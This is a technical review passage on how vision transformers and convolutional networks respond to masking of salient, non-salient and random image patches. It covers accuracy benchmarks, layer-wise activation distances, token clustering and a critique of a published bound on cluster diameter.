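Steps 2 and 3 apply to each layer in turn, so after layer 12 the class token and the prediction are identical in both runs, apart from rounding errors.

The argument holds only if the patches are masked in every layer, including the first. In any unmasked layer, the class token could attend to the hidden patches and retain information from them. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) compares removing patches straight after the embedding with masking attention from some layer k to the last. If k is 8, for example, the masking is equivalent to dropping the tokens just before layer 8, when the visible tokens may already contain some of the dropped tokens' content.

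Unlike the other method, attention masking keeps the hidden tokens, which still attend to the visible tokens and change from layer to layer. This does not affect a prediction from the class token. But some models, such as the Swin transformer that Naseer and colleagues also tested, average all their patch tokens to make a prediction. A researcher who masks attention in these models has to leave the hidden tokens out of the average. The same applies to any activation measurement that averages over patches.

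## Output experiments: accuracy under salient, non-salient and random masking

In the experiment that introduced PatchDrop, Naseer and colleagues masked patches in all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and counted how often each model still ranked the correct class first. They measured only the final prediction, so the results don't show the effect of masking at any particular depth. They averaged random masking over five runs because the masks vary, but ran salient and non-salient masking once each because DINO's ranking always gives the same masks for an image.

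### Accuracy under random masks

Most of the tested models were vision transformers, including several sizes of DeiT, which has the ViT architecture but relies on heavy data augmentation during training. They were compared mainly with the convolutional network ResNet-50.

| Patches hidden at random | Patches visible | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 | ResNet-50 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 98 | DeiT-S | 70% |
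| 50% | 98 | DeiT-B | 75.5% |
| 80% | 39 | DeiT | up to about 60% |
| 90% | 20 | DeiT-B | 37% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing. Model size doesn't explain the gap at 50% masking, because DeiT-S has about 22 million parameters and ResNet-50 has about 23 million.

Another test suggests that ResNet-50 has trouble with the black areas themselves. Naseer and colleagues shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black frame of 224 by 224. The picture then fills 64 patches, and the other 132 are black. DeiT-S still classified 62.9% of the images correctly on average, with almost no difference between the corners, while ResNet-50 classified only 5.4% correctly. The picture is smaller and less sharp than usual, which will have lowered both models' accuracy somewhat, but no part of the object is missing. Accuracy under a black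 mask therefore depends on how well a model handles black areas as well as on what the mask hides.

### Salient and non-salient masks at 50%

Naseer and colleagues report that DeiT-B's accuracy was 81.7% on intact images and 75.5% with half the patches hidden at random. Accuracy under the other two masks was 68.1% and 71.3%, but the caption's labels for these masks are probably swapped. The caption labels the 68.1% mask "non-salient" but describes it as covering half of the foreground, and labels the 71.3% mask "salient" but describes it as covering half of the background. The accompanying text also lists the masks in the order random, foreground, background. If the labels are swapped, 68.1% is the result for the salient mask and 71.3% is the result for the non-salient one. The figures are worth checking against DeiT-B's accuracy curves in the main part of the paper before they are used.

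Even with the right labels, the figures don't show whether the object or the background matters more, because masks defined by their share of saliency generally differ in size. The 98 highest-ranked patches always hold at least half of the saliency, so at 50% a salient mask hides at most 98 patches, while a non-salient mask hides at least 98 and possibly far more.

Despite these limits, the results show that hiding the patches DINO ranks highest lowers accuracy more than hiding random ones, whether the printed labels are correct or swapped. Random masking hid 98 patches and lowered DeiT-B's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. The salient mask hid at most 98 patches, but lowered accuracy by 10.4 points if the labels are correct, or 13.6 if they are swapped. The larger drop could be due to the content of the salient patches, or to their tendency to lie next to each other, so that masking them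 leaves one large hole.

The non-salient result is much harder to interpret without knowing how many patches the mask hid. If it typically hid 150, an accuracy of 71.3% would be well above that of a random mask of the same size, and the remaining object patches would be unusually informative. If it hid 100, the same accuracy would be slightly below that of a random mask, and the background would seem to matter.

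### Does the mask's grid favour the transformer?

PatchDrop hides squares on the same 16-pixel grid that the transformers use to divide the image into patches. This could give the transformers an unfair advantage over ResNet-50. An aligned mask that hides half of the 196 patches leaves the other 98 intact. Shifting the mask slightly sideways and down makes each patch overlap four mask squares. All four are visible only 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of the time, so about 12 patches stay intact and most of the others lose some of their pixels.

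Naseer and colleagues tried such an offset and found similar trends, with the transformers still more accurate than ResNet-50. The exception was ViT-L, whose accuracy fell significantly compared with the aligned masks. They suggest that its size (over 300 million parameters) or its lack of DeiT's augmentation may explain the drop. Its accuracy also fell with a 16 by 16 grid, whose 14-pixel squares cut across the patches too. Elsewhere they attribute ViT-L's high accuracy relative to the other models to its size. They tested neither explanation, and size alone can hardly account for both the high accuracy and the drop.

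They also varied the size of the squares:

- With a 7 by 7 grid, each square covers exactly four patches. The transformers did better here than with grids that don't fit their patches.
- With a 4 by 4 grid, the gap between the transformers and the convolutional networks became much smaller. Naseer and colleagues think that such large squares remove every clue to the object when the mask covers most of the image. However, these squares are three and a half patches wide, so the test changes both size and alignment.
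- With single-pixel masks at 50%, every patch loses about 128 of its 256 pixels. All models generally did worse than under patch masks of the same total area, but the transformers again beat ResNet-50.

Aligning the masks with the patch grid increases the transformers' lead but does not fully explain it. The lead does not depend on the class token either, because three versions of the Swin transformer, which has no class token, also did better than ResNet-50. Three versions of RegNetY, a stronger family of convolutional networks, tolerated masks better than ResNet-50 but behaved much like other convolutional networks. DeiT-T, the smallest DeiT, clearly outperformed all three.

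### The three masks as a benchmark

Later papers reused the three masks to compare training methods. In *TransMix*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) modified CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. TransMix instead mixes the labels according to how much of the class token's attention falls on each photograph. This raised DeiT-S's accuracy on intact images from 79.8% to 80.7%. The model was also more accurate under all three masks at every masking level, especially when they removed more than 70% of the information.

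*MixPro* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a further improvement over TransMix at every level, and 81.3% accuracy on intact images. (The paper describes the benchmark's 14 by 14 grid as having 256 patches, but a grid of that size has 196.) MixPro mixes two photographs in squares aligned with the patches, so its training images are laid out much like a random PatchDrop mask, with pieces of a second photograph in place of the black squares. Familiarity with this layout may explain part of the improvement.

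An accuracy curve that stays flat as patches are masked is the best result for a benchmark but close to the least useful for attribution, because it doesn't indicate which patches the model used. If a model recognises a dog with the dog hidden and also with the background hidden, each region is sufficient without the other, and the model may have used both or only one for the intact image.

Accuracy can also miss a loss of evidence. If masking patches in an image of a dog lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.40 and no other class rises above 0.10, the prediction still counts as correct, even though the model has lost more than half of its confidence.

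### Two ways to survive a mask

Two models can be equally accurate under a mask for different reasons. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2024) distinguishes compositional from disjunctive decisions. A compositional model adds up evidence from many parts of the image, so its confidence falls slowly as those parts are masked. A disjunctive model can be confident from any one of several small combinations of parts, so it tolerates a mask that leaves one combination visible.

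To measure this, they divided each of 5,000 ImageNet images into 49 squares and searched for small sets of squares that were enough for the model's prediction. A set N counted if

$$f_c(N)\ge 0.9\,f_c(I)\quad\text{and}\quad \max_{n\subset N} f_c(n)<0.9\,f_c(I)$$

where f_c(I) is the probability of the predicted class c for the full image, and f_c(N) is its probability when only the squares in N are visible and the rest are blurred. The set must therefore keep at least 90% of the original confidence, and no smaller set within it may do the same. They then removed squares from each set one by one and counted the subsets, called sub-explanations, that still kept at least half of the original confidence. A compositional model should have many of these.

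| Model | Sufficient sets per image | Squares per set | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50-C2, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled from a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| Swin-T with smaller attention windows | 8.1 | 7.5 | 4,276 |
| The same Swin-T with batch normalisation | 9.4 | 7.2 | 943 |

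DeiT-S is more compositional than either ResNet-50, while its distilled version, which learned partly by copying a convolutional network, is more disjunctive. Set size explains some of the difference between the two DeiTs, because each additional square doubles the number of possible subsets. DeiT-S's sets of 7.7 squares have about four times as many subsets as the distilled version's sets of 5.8, and DeiT-S has about five times as many sub-explanations. But set size explains little of the difference between DeiT-S and the older ResNet-50, whose sets are almost as large but yield only an eighth as many sub-explanations.

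Masking results can be misleading in different ways for disjunctive and compositional models. In a disjunctive model, as in the earlier example of the dog's two eyes, hiding one sufficient set may change nothing while another is still visible. In a compositional model, every part contributes a little, so masking lowers the class probability long before it affects accuracy. Recording the probability or the logit along with accuracy would reveal this drop without additional masks.

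Alternative sufficient sets alone are unlikely to explain high accuracy under heavy random masking. Suppose a model has ten sufficient sets of six squares each. A random mask that hides each square with a probability of one half leaves each set fully visible 1 time in 64, so the chance that any of the ten stays fully visible is at most 16%. The search may miss some sets, but a model that is right 70% of the time under such a mask must often be relying on incomplete sets, with lower confidence.

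ResNet-50 kept 90% of its confidence with 7.3 of 49 squares visible, or about 15% of the image. These squares were larger than PatchDrop's, the search had selected them for their effect, and the rest of the image was blurred instead of black. Still, the network can recognise many objects from a small part of the image, so missing content alone cannot explain its 0.1% accuracy under PatchDrop.

In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues made an attribution map with one model and used it to decide which parts of the image to show another. Models of the same type responded most similarly. Maps from older convolutional networks worked well for all the models, but maps from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, worked much less well for the older networks. This is further evidence that the same salient mask can suit one architecture better than another.

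### Architecture or training?

Naseer and colleagues attribute the transformers' tolerance of masking to attention, which can shift towards the patches that remain visible. They considered two other explanations. The first was that the models rely on local texture, which survives in the visible patches, but the transformers were less biased towards texture than comparable convolutional networks. The second was that position embeddings help the model fill in what is missing. They rejected this because shuffling the patches reduced accuracy relatively little, though shuffling tests only indirectly how a model copes with missing patches.

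The paper's best evidence for the role of architecture comes from DeiT models trained without the usual augmentation on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with the local texture removed. These models still tolerated masks better than a ResNet-50 trained on the same images, so augmentation can't be the whole explanation.

Training also matters. TransMix and MixPro changed DeiT-S's accuracy under masking without changing its architecture. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, distillation reduced the number of sub-explanations for DeiT-S by about 80%, and the newer training recipes increased the number of sufficient sets for ResNet-50.

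Jiang and colleagues also found that the choice of normalisation, which is separate from attention, affects a model's decisions. Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which rescales the channels of a token together, while many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately. Switching Swin-T to batch normalisation cut its sub-explanations from 4,276 to 943, and ConvNeXt showed a similar drop. They suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the prediction. Normalisation is thus a likely cause of the models' different decisions, but the study did not measure accuracy under PatchDrop, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy normalisation accounts for. Measuring that would require training each architecture with each normalisation and each recipe, then applying the same masks to all of them.

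In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) used DINOv2, a successor to DINO, to distinguish 196 types of car. They covered up to 90% of the image with smooth random shapes, filled with either plain grey or cut-outs of foliage, smoke or rubble. They fine-tuned copies of the model on images with different maximum amounts of grey cover. Each copy did best on test images whose cover was close to the maximum it had seen in training, and no copy was best at every level of cover. A ranking of models by accuracy at 50% masking may therefore partly reflect how much of the image was usually missing during training.

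For a model fine-tuned only on unobstructed cars, covering parts of the image with foliage or rubble reduced accuracy more than covering them with smoke or grey. Gijzen and colleagues built a system that detects the cover, paints it grey and chooses the copy of the model trained for that amount of cover. It improved the area under the curve of accuracy against cover by 23.7 points over fine-tuning on unobstructed images, and by 18.5 over standard training on covered ones. Painting over foliage can't restore the hidden part of the car, so at least some of the original loss in accuracy came from the foliage itself. The shapes covered both car and background, so the experiment can't separate the effect of covering the car from that of covering the background.

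### Finding reliance on patches outside the object

To find out which region a model relies on, one can measure the effect of each patch instead of the accuracy under a large mask. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) does this to look for spurious correlations, cases in which a model uses something that merely tends to accompany the object, such as a watermark. The method computes a delete-one score for every token by dropping it, using the probability of the correct class. It then compares the highest score outside the object's bounding box with the highest score inside it:

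$$\text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{outside}}\Delta_k}{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{inside}}\Delta_k}$$

Here Δ_k is the score of token k, and M-TSI stands for Maximum Token Spuriosity Index. An M-TSI above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the box. Another index, A-TSI, uses the average influence in each region instead of the maximum.

The test covered three ViT-B/16 models, one trained with labels and two initially trained without them, using DINO and MAE. It left out 11,221 ImageNet validation images whose boxes covered more than 160 tokens. All three models classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and at least one model got the other 12,458 wrong. The average M-TSI values were:

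| Images | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Correct, object covers 1–40 tokens | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Correct, object covers 121–160 tokens | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| At least one model wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Since the architecture is the same, the low values for DINO suggest that training affects how much a model relies on the surroundings. However, the values vary widely between images. For the images that all models classified correctly, the standard deviations range from 0.64 to 0.76, about as large as the averages or larger.

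Ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars are among the classes with the highest values, at 2.56 to 4.99 depending on the model. The models could plausibly be using context for these classes, because the object may be no larger than a single token. But chance also partly explains the high M-TSI of small objects, because most tokens lie outside them. If an object covered 20 of the 196 tokens and every token's influence were random, the largest value would fall outside the object's box in 90% of images. For an object covering 140 tokens, the figure would be 29%. The table's trend with object size is therefore weak evidence that the models rely on context, unless it is compared with the trend for randomly placed boxes of the same size.

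The boxes can also be wrong. Some leave out part of the object, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* gives the example of a rapeseed field whose box covers only a few plants. Replacing boxes with exact outlines usually changed the index by less than 0.05. Neither kind of annotation identifies which cues are truly spurious, and there were no labels of spurious cues to check the index against.

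Redundancy is a bigger problem, because the method drops only one token at a time. In the model trained with labels, removing the most influential token lowered the probability of the correct class by just 0.06 on average, and removing the top 20 lowered it by 0.20. For MAE, the drops were 0.03 and 0.08. A dog's near-duplicate patches may each score almost zero, while removing a watermark that appears only once shows its full effect. The index could then exceed 1 even if the model relies far more on the dog than on the watermark. A more direct comparison would drop all the dog's tokens together, and then an equal number of tokens that include the watermark.

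## Activation measurements: what the three masks change from layer to layer

Accuracy under a mask shows whether a prediction survives, but not where in the network the masked and the intact image start to differ. To find that out, a researcher runs the model on both images, stores the tokens after every layer and compares them. The basic measure is the cosine distance:

$$D_{\ell,i}=1-\frac{h_{\ell,i}(x)\cdot h_{\ell,i}(x_{\setminus S})}{\lVert h_{\ell,i}(x)\rVert\;\lVert h_{\ell,i}(x_{\setminus S})\rVert}$$

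Here h_{ℓ,i}(x) is token i after layer ℓ for the intact image, and h_{ℓ,i}(x_∖S) is the same token when the patches in S are masked. The distance depends only on the directions of the two vectors, not their lengths. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point opposite ways.

The masks are always applied at the input, and only the layer where activations are measured varies. For ViT-B/16, one image and one mask give 12 layers × 197 tokens = 2,364 distances, so the researcher has to decide which tokens to look at.

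### Class token, visible patches or masked patches

The class token enters the first layer as the same learned vector in both runs, so its distance starts at 0. Any later distance must come from the patches through attention. It is also the same token under every mask, so it gives the fairest comparison of salient, non-salient and random masks.

The distance for visible patches also starts at 0, and it shows how much the missing content has affected tokens that kept their own content. However, the salient mask leaves mostly background visible, while the non-salient mask leaves mostly the object. Two masks that hide opposite halves of the image share no visible patches. If visible patches change more under the salient mask, the object may matter more, or background tokens may be easier to change.

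Activations at masked patches differ from those in the unmasked image from the start because a fill has replaced the patches' content. In early layers, the size of the difference depends on both the fill and the original content. The difference can shrink in later layers if the token picks up information from its neighbours. If the researcher drops the tokens instead, these positions have no activations to measure.

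Averaging over all patches mixes the last two cases. Suppose masked tokens have a distance of 0.8 and visible tokens a distance of 0.1. The average is 0.24 if the mask hides 20% of the patches and 0.45 if it hides 50%, even though the distance for each kind of token is the same.

### A distance needs a scale

Cosine distances at different layers are hard to compare. Suppose a token's vectors in the intact and masked runs both have length 1 and are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. If a later layer adds the same vector to both, of length 3 and at right angles to each, their cosine similarity rises to 9/10 and their cosine distance drops to 0.1, but the Euclidean distance between them is unchanged. A cosine distance that falls with depth therefore does not prove that the model has recovered the missing content.

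Tokens from different photographs may well share a large component, for example from the position embedding, so even unrelated photographs can be close together. If the distance between unrelated photographs is 0.1 at layer 4 and 0.6 at layer 11, a masking distance of 0.08 is large at layer 4 but small at layer 11. Dividing each masking distance by the distance between unrelated photographs at the same layer would put both layers on one scale. High-norm tokens, which seem to store global information in place of local content, can also distort the distances.

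The fill also affects the result. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for masks that keep an image's class token close to its original value. Over ten images, the token's cosine similarity to that value averaged 0.740 when the non-salient area was filled with grey and 0.918 when it was heavily blurred. The corresponding distances are 0.260 and 0.082, so changing only the fill changed the apparent effect of the same masks by a factor of about three. The comparison favours blur somewhat, because blur keeps some of the content and the search for the masks used a blurred background.

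### Class tokens after the last layer

Naseer and colleagues compared intact and masked images with a correlation instead of a cosine distance:

$$\text{corr}(u,v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat u_i\,\hat v_i,\qquad \hat u_i=\frac{u_i-E[u]}{\sigma(u)}$$

For vision transformers, u and v are class tokens after the last layer. For ResNet-50, they are the features just before the classifier. The results for random masks on the ImageNet validation set were:

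| Model | 25% hidden | 50% hidden | 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| TnT-S | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| T2T-24 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

TnT-S and T2T-24 are vision transformers that process image patches in more elaborate ways. Masking changed the final representation far less in all four transformers than in ResNet-50. With half the patches masked, the same pattern held in each of 12 broad groups of classes, including birds, insects and food.

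Masking can change the class token considerably with little loss of accuracy. With half the patches hidden, DeiT-B lost only 6.2 percentage points of accuracy, but the correlation between the masked and intact tokens was 0.77, so the intact token's values account for just 59% of the variance in the masked token's. The classifier evidently tolerates a good deal of change, so a change in the token doesn't necessarily mean a change in the prediction.

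It isn't entirely clear what the correlations average over. Naseer and colleagues define u and v over the whole validation set, but they give a standard deviation with each value (0.10 for DeiT-B at 50%), which suggests one correlation per image. Correlating a single feature across many images subtracts that feature's average, and with it anything that all images share, whereas correlating all the features of one image keeps what is shared. In that case, class tokens from unrelated photographs could also be correlated, and the table doesn't report that correlation as a baseline. ResNet-50's 0.07 suggests a low baseline for that network, but DeiT-B's could be higher.

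A more useful baseline would be another photograph of the same class. The classifier predicts the class from the last class token, so photographs of two different beagles probably produce similar tokens. A correlation of 0.77 might then mean that the token still encodes the class but has lost much of the detail specific to the photograph.

These correlations cover one reading layer and one kind of mask. They can't show where in the network the difference arises, or whether losing the object changes the class token more than losing the background.

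### Attention moves away from black squares

Naseer and colleagues mapped attention at several layers. They applied one fixed random mask to every validation image and averaged DeiT-B's attention over all the images, separately for each head. Early layers attended to the whole image, including the black squares, while deeper layers attended more to the visible patches. They also mapped all 12 layers of the smaller DeiT-T, using the shrunken, black-framed photographs from their accuracy test. Attention in the later layers again concentrated on the photograph and followed it when its position changed.

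The paper uses the maps to support its explanation that attention shifts to the visible patches. The maps do show that the model distinguishes black squares from photograph. But averaging over 50,000 images with the same mask blurs out the objects and leaves only what the images have in common, mostly the mask. The average therefore can't show whether attention moved towards the remaining parts of the object or just towards anything that wasn't black.

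If the early layers attend to the black squares, the visible tokens and the class token absorb some information about the fill, and the residual connections carry it forward after the later layers stop attending to the squares. Part of the distance at layer 12 may therefore come from the fill, even if the attention maps at that layer show no attention to the masked area.

### Reading the class at every layer

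A class readout applies the model's final classifier to a token from an earlier layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it on the class token to find the first layer at which the correct class ranks highest. A researcher can also compare the logit for a class such as "dog" at each layer of a masked and an intact run to see whether masking raised or lowered it, which a cosine distance doesn't show.

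Naseer and colleagues applied DeiT's classifier to the class token of each layer on intact images and got the highest accuracy from the last few layers. The lower accuracy of earlier layers could mean that they lack the information, or that they hold it in a form the classifier can't use because it was trained on tokens from the last layer.

The readout also works on patch tokens. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, gave each token a score

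$$r=1-\frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

with rank 0 for the class with the highest logit. They then counted the tokens with a score of exactly 1, which put the correct class first. In ViT-B/32, a model with 32-pixel patches, 60.73% of patch tokens did so in the last layer, although training had only ever applied the classifier to the class token. On average, both patch tokens and class tokens scored higher with depth. Tokens on the object identified the class earlier than tokens on the background, but in deep layers both did so often.

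Patch tokens get this information from each other. When Vilas and colleagues set the attention between different patches to zero, the rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Cutting the patches off from the class token did not change the rate.

They also removed either all object tokens or all background tokens from the input of ViT-B/32, using human-drawn outlines, and read the tokens that were left:

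| Tokens read in the last layer | Intact image | Other group removed |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

Here the salient and non-salient masks remove tokens entirely, so the masked patches need no fill, and activation is measured at the patches that remain. Removing the background (the non-salient mask) lowered the object tokens' activation rate by 38% of its original value, while removing the object (the salient mask) lowered the background tokens' rate by 31%. Object tokens therefore seem to depend on the background at least as much as background tokens depend on the object, which would be unexpected if information only flowed outwards from the object.

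However, the two removals differ in size from image to image, and there is no random removal of the same size to compare them with. If the background covers more patches than the object, removing it takes away more information overall. The result with every object token removed is more informative, because 38.68% of the background tokens still rank the correct class first. This may be because the model has learned which surroundings go with which class. Parts of the object in patches along its outline could also contribute.

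Background tokens can hold enough class information to be misleading. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) scored the patches of a ViT-B/16 trained with labels by how strongly their features correlate with the class token. Most of the highest-scoring patches were in the background. Masking the highest-scoring patches in the image did not reduce accuracy, even with more than half the patches masked, and could raise it by 1.2%. Masking the lowest-scoring patches cut accuracy by up to 60%. The paper attributes these results to information about the object spreading into the background tokens.

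The distance at visible patches may reflect information from the hidden ones. If a salient mask hides a dog and the tokens for the lawn change a great deal, those tokens may have carried information about the dog in the intact run, and the model may not be using the lawn at all.

### The share of the change that stays in place

To measure this spread directly, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, calculated what share of the total change remains at the tokens of the altered region:

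$$L_\ell=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}\lVert h_{\ell,i}(x)-h_{\ell,i}(x_{\setminus S})\rVert}{\sum_{i}\lVert h_{\ell,i}(x)-h_{\ell,i}(x_{\setminus S})\rVert}$$

The denominator sums over all tokens, including the class token. Before the first layer, only tokens in S differ, so the share, which the paper calls locality, is 1. It falls as other tokens begin to differ.

They tested ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 on composite photographs in which they could change the background or an accompanying object and leave the rest as it was. One dataset, Waterbirds, shows birds against land or water. The altered image is still a complete photograph, so this method avoids most of the problems caused by masking with black squares. They kept only image pairs in which the change lowered the logit of the original prediction by at least a set amount.

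In 88.5% of the Waterbirds pairs for ViT-B/16, and 82.9% of the pairs from a second dataset, UrbanCars, locality declined before activation patching at the masked region's own tokens stopped reversing the effect on the prediction. The difference had begun to spread beyond the region while those tokens still determined much of the outcome, so low locality doesn't mean that they have become irrelevant.

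The size of the region limits how far locality can fall. If all 197 tokens changed equally, a background of 150 patches would have a locality of 150/197 = 0.76, and an object of 20 patches would have 0.10. Comparing the two directly would make the background's effect look far more local. The formula also uses plain distances rather than cosines, so a few tokens with very large norms can dominate both sums.

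How fast the change spreads also depends on the model's training. In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) studied MAE, which learns by reconstructing photographs from a quarter of their patches. Its attention reached an average of 80 to 120 pixels in every layer, whereas the early layers of a standard ViT attended mostly to nearby patches. A missing patch can therefore affect distant tokens from the first layer in MAE, but may take several layers to do so in another model with the same architecture.

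Shrivastava and colleagues also made 100 random masks for the same photograph and averaged the patch tokens under each mask. The averages all pointed in nearly the same direction, and for one photograph their lengths stayed between 92.4 and 95.4. MAE was trained with masks like these, which may partly explain the stability. Averaging also hides differences. With 49 visible tokens, it shrinks independent random changes to a seventh of their size, so individual tokens could vary a lot more than their mean.

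### Clusters of object tokens under the three masks

Nguyen and colleagues compared random, salient and non-salient masks at every layer of a pretrained ViT. They measured whether tokens from the same object become similar to each other, and whether masking prevents it.

The images came from PASCAL VOC 2009, whose human-drawn outlines defined saliency. A patch counted as part of an object if the object covered at least 40% of it. Each image had to contain at least two objects, with at least three patches each. DBSCAN grouped the tokens at every layer. This algorithm joins points into a cluster when chains of close neighbours connect them, and it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

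They rated the clusters in several ways:

- Purity is the share of tokens that have the most common label in their cluster, such as "dog" or "background".
- The silhouette score compares a token's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster, as (b − a)/max(a, b). With a = 2 and b = 5, it is 0.6.
- The unique label ratio is the number of different labels that dominate at least one cluster, divided by the number of labels in the image.
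- The average cosine similarity shows how alike the tokens are within a cluster, or within an object.

On 500 intact images, purity, the silhouette score and the label ratio all rose with depth. Purity alone would be weak evidence, because trivial clusterings can score well on it. In an image with 150 background patches out of 196, putting every token in one cluster gives a purity of 0.77, and giving each token its own cluster gives 1. Neither clustering would raise the silhouette score and the label ratio, so the rise in these two measures makes the finding more convincing.

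They then set the pixels of the chosen patches to zero. The masking ratio r went from 0.2 to 0.8, but it is a share of something different for each mask:

| Mask | r is a share of | Valid images at r = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | all patches | 494, 438, 337, 177 |
| Salient | object patches | 494, 441, 355, 194 |
| Non-salient | background patches | 530 at every ratio |

Under random masks, all the scores fell as r grew, but at any given r they still rose with depth. In the example image, object tokens formed clusters in the deeper layers up to r = 0.6. At r = 0.8, the model could barely separate object from background, though tokens of the same object stayed closer together and received more of the class token's attention than other tokens did.

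Salient masks affected purity most. The clusters mixed different objects more as r grew, while the label ratio changed only modestly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model may separate a cat from a dog more easily than one cat from another. Tokens of the same object again grew more similar with depth, even when the mask hid most of that object.

Masking non-salient patches did the least harm. When more of the background was masked, objects formed distinct clusters from the first layers, and the label ratio rose. The other scores hardly changed.

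### Different masks, different images

These results fit the idea that object patches matter most for how the model groups its tokens, but the three sets of curves are not directly comparable. In an image with 60 object patches and 136 background patches, at r = 0.8, the random mask hides 157 patches, the salient mask 48 and the non-salient mask 109. On average, the random mask hides as many object patches as the salient mask and as many background patches as the non-salient mask, so it is not a matched control for either.

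This also explains why the random and salient masks leave such similar numbers of valid images. Both remove the same share of each object on average, and an image stops being valid once it no longer has two objects with three patches each.

The loss of images is a bigger problem. Of the 494 images at r = 0.2, 177 (36%) remain at r = 0.8 under the random mask and 194 (39%) under the salient mask. An object needs about 15 patches to keep three of them at r = 0.8, but only about four at r = 0.2. The curves for heavy masking therefore describe images with large objects, while those for light masking also include images with small ones. If large objects are easier to cluster, which seems likely, the curves understate the damage from heavy masking.

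The non-salient mask uses the same 530 images at every ratio, so comparing its results between ratios is sound. Comparing them with results for the other masks is unsound because the sets of images differ. At r = 0.8, the comparison is between 530 images and fewer than 200 with unusually large objects. Computing every curve on only the images that remain valid under all masks and ratios would fix this.

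### The black background splits in two

The early clusters under non-salient masks may have another cause. Before the first layer, the tokens of black patches differ only in their position embeddings, so DBSCAN can already group them into one background cluster. Covering the background with a uniform colour makes it easier to separate from the object, regardless of how well the model can separate a real background.

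Nguyen and colleagues found that when the background of an example image was blacked out, the background tokens formed one cluster in the first layers but two separate clusters at layers 6 and 11. They reasoned that, since the content of the black patches could not explain the split, only position could influence how strongly each patch attends to the object. Black patches near the object might attend to it more than distant ones do, take in more information about it, and so drift apart from them.

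To check this, they filled the background with random noise instead, which differs from patch to patch and should therefore reduce the influence of position. In their example, the background tokens then stayed in a single cluster.

Both fills removed the same content, but the choice of fill determined whether masked tokens formed one group or two. A researcher who saw only the black version might have concluded that the model divides the background into two regions. This kind of missingness bias can affect any distance or cluster score that includes masked tokens.

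The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the artefact. Nguyen and colleagues show only one image with noise, and they drew the clusters with t-SNE, a method for plotting long vectors in two dimensions that can exaggerate gaps. Colouring each masked token by its distance from the object would test their explanation directly. If they are right, one cluster should contain tokens near the object and the other should contain tokens far from it.

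They also made pictures of the information each layer retains under the three masks. The object was nearly gone under the salient mask, partly there under the random mask and almost intact under the non-salient one. This result follows from the method, which multiplies each patch's pixels by the model's input filters and then weights the products by attention from layer to layer. A patch of zeros gives a product of zero, which stays zero whatever the attention weights are. Masked patches would therefore be blank in these pictures even if the model had inferred exactly what was behind them.

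### A theorem about shrinking clusters

Nguyen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why tokens of the same object should move together. Let d(Z) be the largest distance between any two tokens in a set Z. For the set Z_t of all tokens at layer t, they prove

$$d(Z_{t+1})\le d(Z_t)$$

This is because each new token in their model is a weighted average of the old ones, with positive weights that add up to 1. Such an average can't lie outside the region that the old tokens span, so the new tokens can't be further apart than the old ones.

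For a single cluster m, with A tokens outside it and all attention weights between clusters lying between ε_l and ε_u, the corrected version in their appendix is

$$d(Z^m_{t+1})<(1-A\epsilon_l)^2\,d(Z^m_t)+A\epsilon_u(A\epsilon_u+2)\,d(Z_t)$$

This is meant to show that a cluster tightens when its tokens pay little attention to the rest of the image. To see how much it proves, take 196 patches plus the class token, a cluster of 40 tokens, and uniform attention, so that every weight is about 1/197. Then A is 157, Aε is 0.80, and the bound comes to

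$$0.04\,d(Z^m_t)+2.23\,d(Z_t)$$

The cluster is part of the full set, so the inequality for all tokens already limits its new diameter to at most d(Z_t). The cluster bound allows more than twice that. The actual new diameter is 0, because under uniform attention all tokens receive the same average and become identical.

Nor can other attention weights rescue it. Write y for Aε_l. Since ε_u is at least as large as ε_l, and the full set is at least as wide as the cluster, the right-hand side is never smaller than

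$$\big((1-y)^2+y^2+2y\big)\,d(Z^m_t)=(1+2y^2)\,d(Z^m_t)$$

The bound is never below the cluster's current diameter, so it can't prove that a cluster shrinks. At best, when attention between clusters vanishes, it shows that the cluster doesn't grow.

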